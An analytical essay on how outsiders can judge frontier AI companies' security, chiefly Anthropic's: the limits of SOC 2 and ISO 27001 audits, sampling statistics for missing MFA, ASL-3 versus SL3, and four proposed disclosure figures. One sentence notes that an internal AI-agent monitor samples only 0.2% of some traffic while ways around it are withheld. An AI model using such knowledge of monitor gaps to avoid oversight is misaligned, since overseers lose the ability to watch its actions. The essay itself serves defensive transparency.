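Anthropic holds the two certifications that business customers most often ask for, SOC 2 and ISO 27001. In a SOC 2 audit, the company describes a system and its controls, and an accountant checks them against a set of criteria. Anthropic has a Type 2 report, which covers both the design of the controls and whether they worked over a period, usually several months. A Type 1 report covers only their design on one date. ISO 27001, an international standard for managing security, requires a company to assess its own risks, choose controls to address them, and justify omitting any control on a standard list.

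These audits are useful because someone independent has checked that the company has written rules, gives people access for a reason and removes it when they leave. But the company chooses which systems the audit covers, and neither standard requires phishing-resistant login, so a company whose staff use text-message codes can pass both. The full SOC 2 report, which describes the tests and any failures, usually goes only to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement.

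Auditors also test samples, which are a poor way to find a few unprotected accounts. If 40 of a company's 2,000 accounts lack MFA, its coverage is 98%, and an auditor who picks 25 accounts at random has a 60% chance of missing all 40 (0.98²⁵). If only four lack MFA, the chance is 95%. An auditor who inspects the central login rule will learn more, but will still miss any account that doesn't use the central login, which was the case for one of Snowflake's demo accounts.

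Audits designed for AI companies could go further. Anthropic says outside auditors examined an early design of its stricter controls and suggested important improvements. Its current policy also provides for an outside review, about once a year, of whether it followed its main procedural commitments. That review covers procedures, "not substantive outcomes", so reviewers could confirm that Anthropic published a risk report on time without testing whether anyone can phish its staff.

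Anthropic's policy requires a full external review of a risk report only when the report is significantly redacted and covers a model that can automate AI research. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also request one. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary on the August report, notes that the trust had not requested one and argues that it should next time.

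### Estimates of companies' security levels

The outside ratings that put Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below SL3 are estimates, and neither company has published an independent assessment that would establish its actual level.

Anthropic's ASL-3 is a different standard from RAND's SL3, despite the similar names. Both require protection against cybercriminals and industrial spies. SL3 also covers insiders, but ASL-3 excludes those who have or can request access to systems that process model weights, and these employees are the best placed to steal the weights. A company could therefore meet ASL-3 without meeting SL3.

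According to ai.rud.is's summary of the August report, Anthropic says no frontier developer can currently stop sophisticated insiders or states that use new software flaws. Anthropic's policy recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly in line with SL4 once models can replace scarce experts in developing new biological weapons, or can automate AI research, but it doesn't commit Anthropic to meeting that recommendation on its own.

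Anthropic aims to complete a "strong majority" of a list of key security improvements by July 2027. It describes this goal as "leveling up across the board" and reasons that security depends on the weakest link. That reasoning is right, but outsiders can't see the full list. They would have to take Anthropic's word that it had met the goal, and wouldn't know whether the unfinished items included the weakest link.

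### Four figures that would let outsiders judge

A company could answer most questions about its baseline with four figures, published once or twice a year:

1. The share and number of accounts that accept only phishing-resistant login. The count should include contractors, test accounts and accounts at outside services, and should list automated accounts separately.
2. The number of open exceptions, the age of the oldest, and how many of them involve access to weights or unpublished research.
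3. The share of devices that install updates by the deadline, with a separate figure for flaws that attackers are already using.
4. The results of simulated attacks by outside testers: how many they tried, how many gave them an account, how far they got and how long the company took to notice.

The number of attempts matters because a small test can miss weaknesses. If testers try to take over ten accounts and fail every time, the true success rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/10)). After 100 failures and no successes, the upper limit is 3%. The testers should also try to take over accounts through the help desk.

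Anthropic probably has some of these figures already. In May 2025 it said it was working to reduce exceptions to its controls and to improve the metrics it uses to resolve them on time. It also reported that 5.2% of employees worked in security or related roles, just inside the 5–10% range its policy expected. That figure indicates the company's level of effort but doesn't measure how many accounts are still unprotected.

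The main argument for secrecy is that attackers could use the figures. That is a good reason to withhold the names of exempt systems or the details of a successful test, but a weaker one for withholding totals, since an attacker who learns that four accounts in 2,000 accept a password still has to find them. Microsoft publishes its coverage even though Russian intelligence has exploited a gap in it. Anthropic has published comparable figures about its AI agents, including that one monitor checks only 0.2% of some internal traffic, but has withheld the ways to get around the monitoring.

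A company that publishes a coverage figure will also be tempted to improve it by changing which accounts it counts. For example, moving old test accounts into an "inactive" category would raise the percentage without protecting any of them. Each report should give the total number of accounts and explain any change in which accounts are counted, and an outside reviewer should compare the total with the company's login records.
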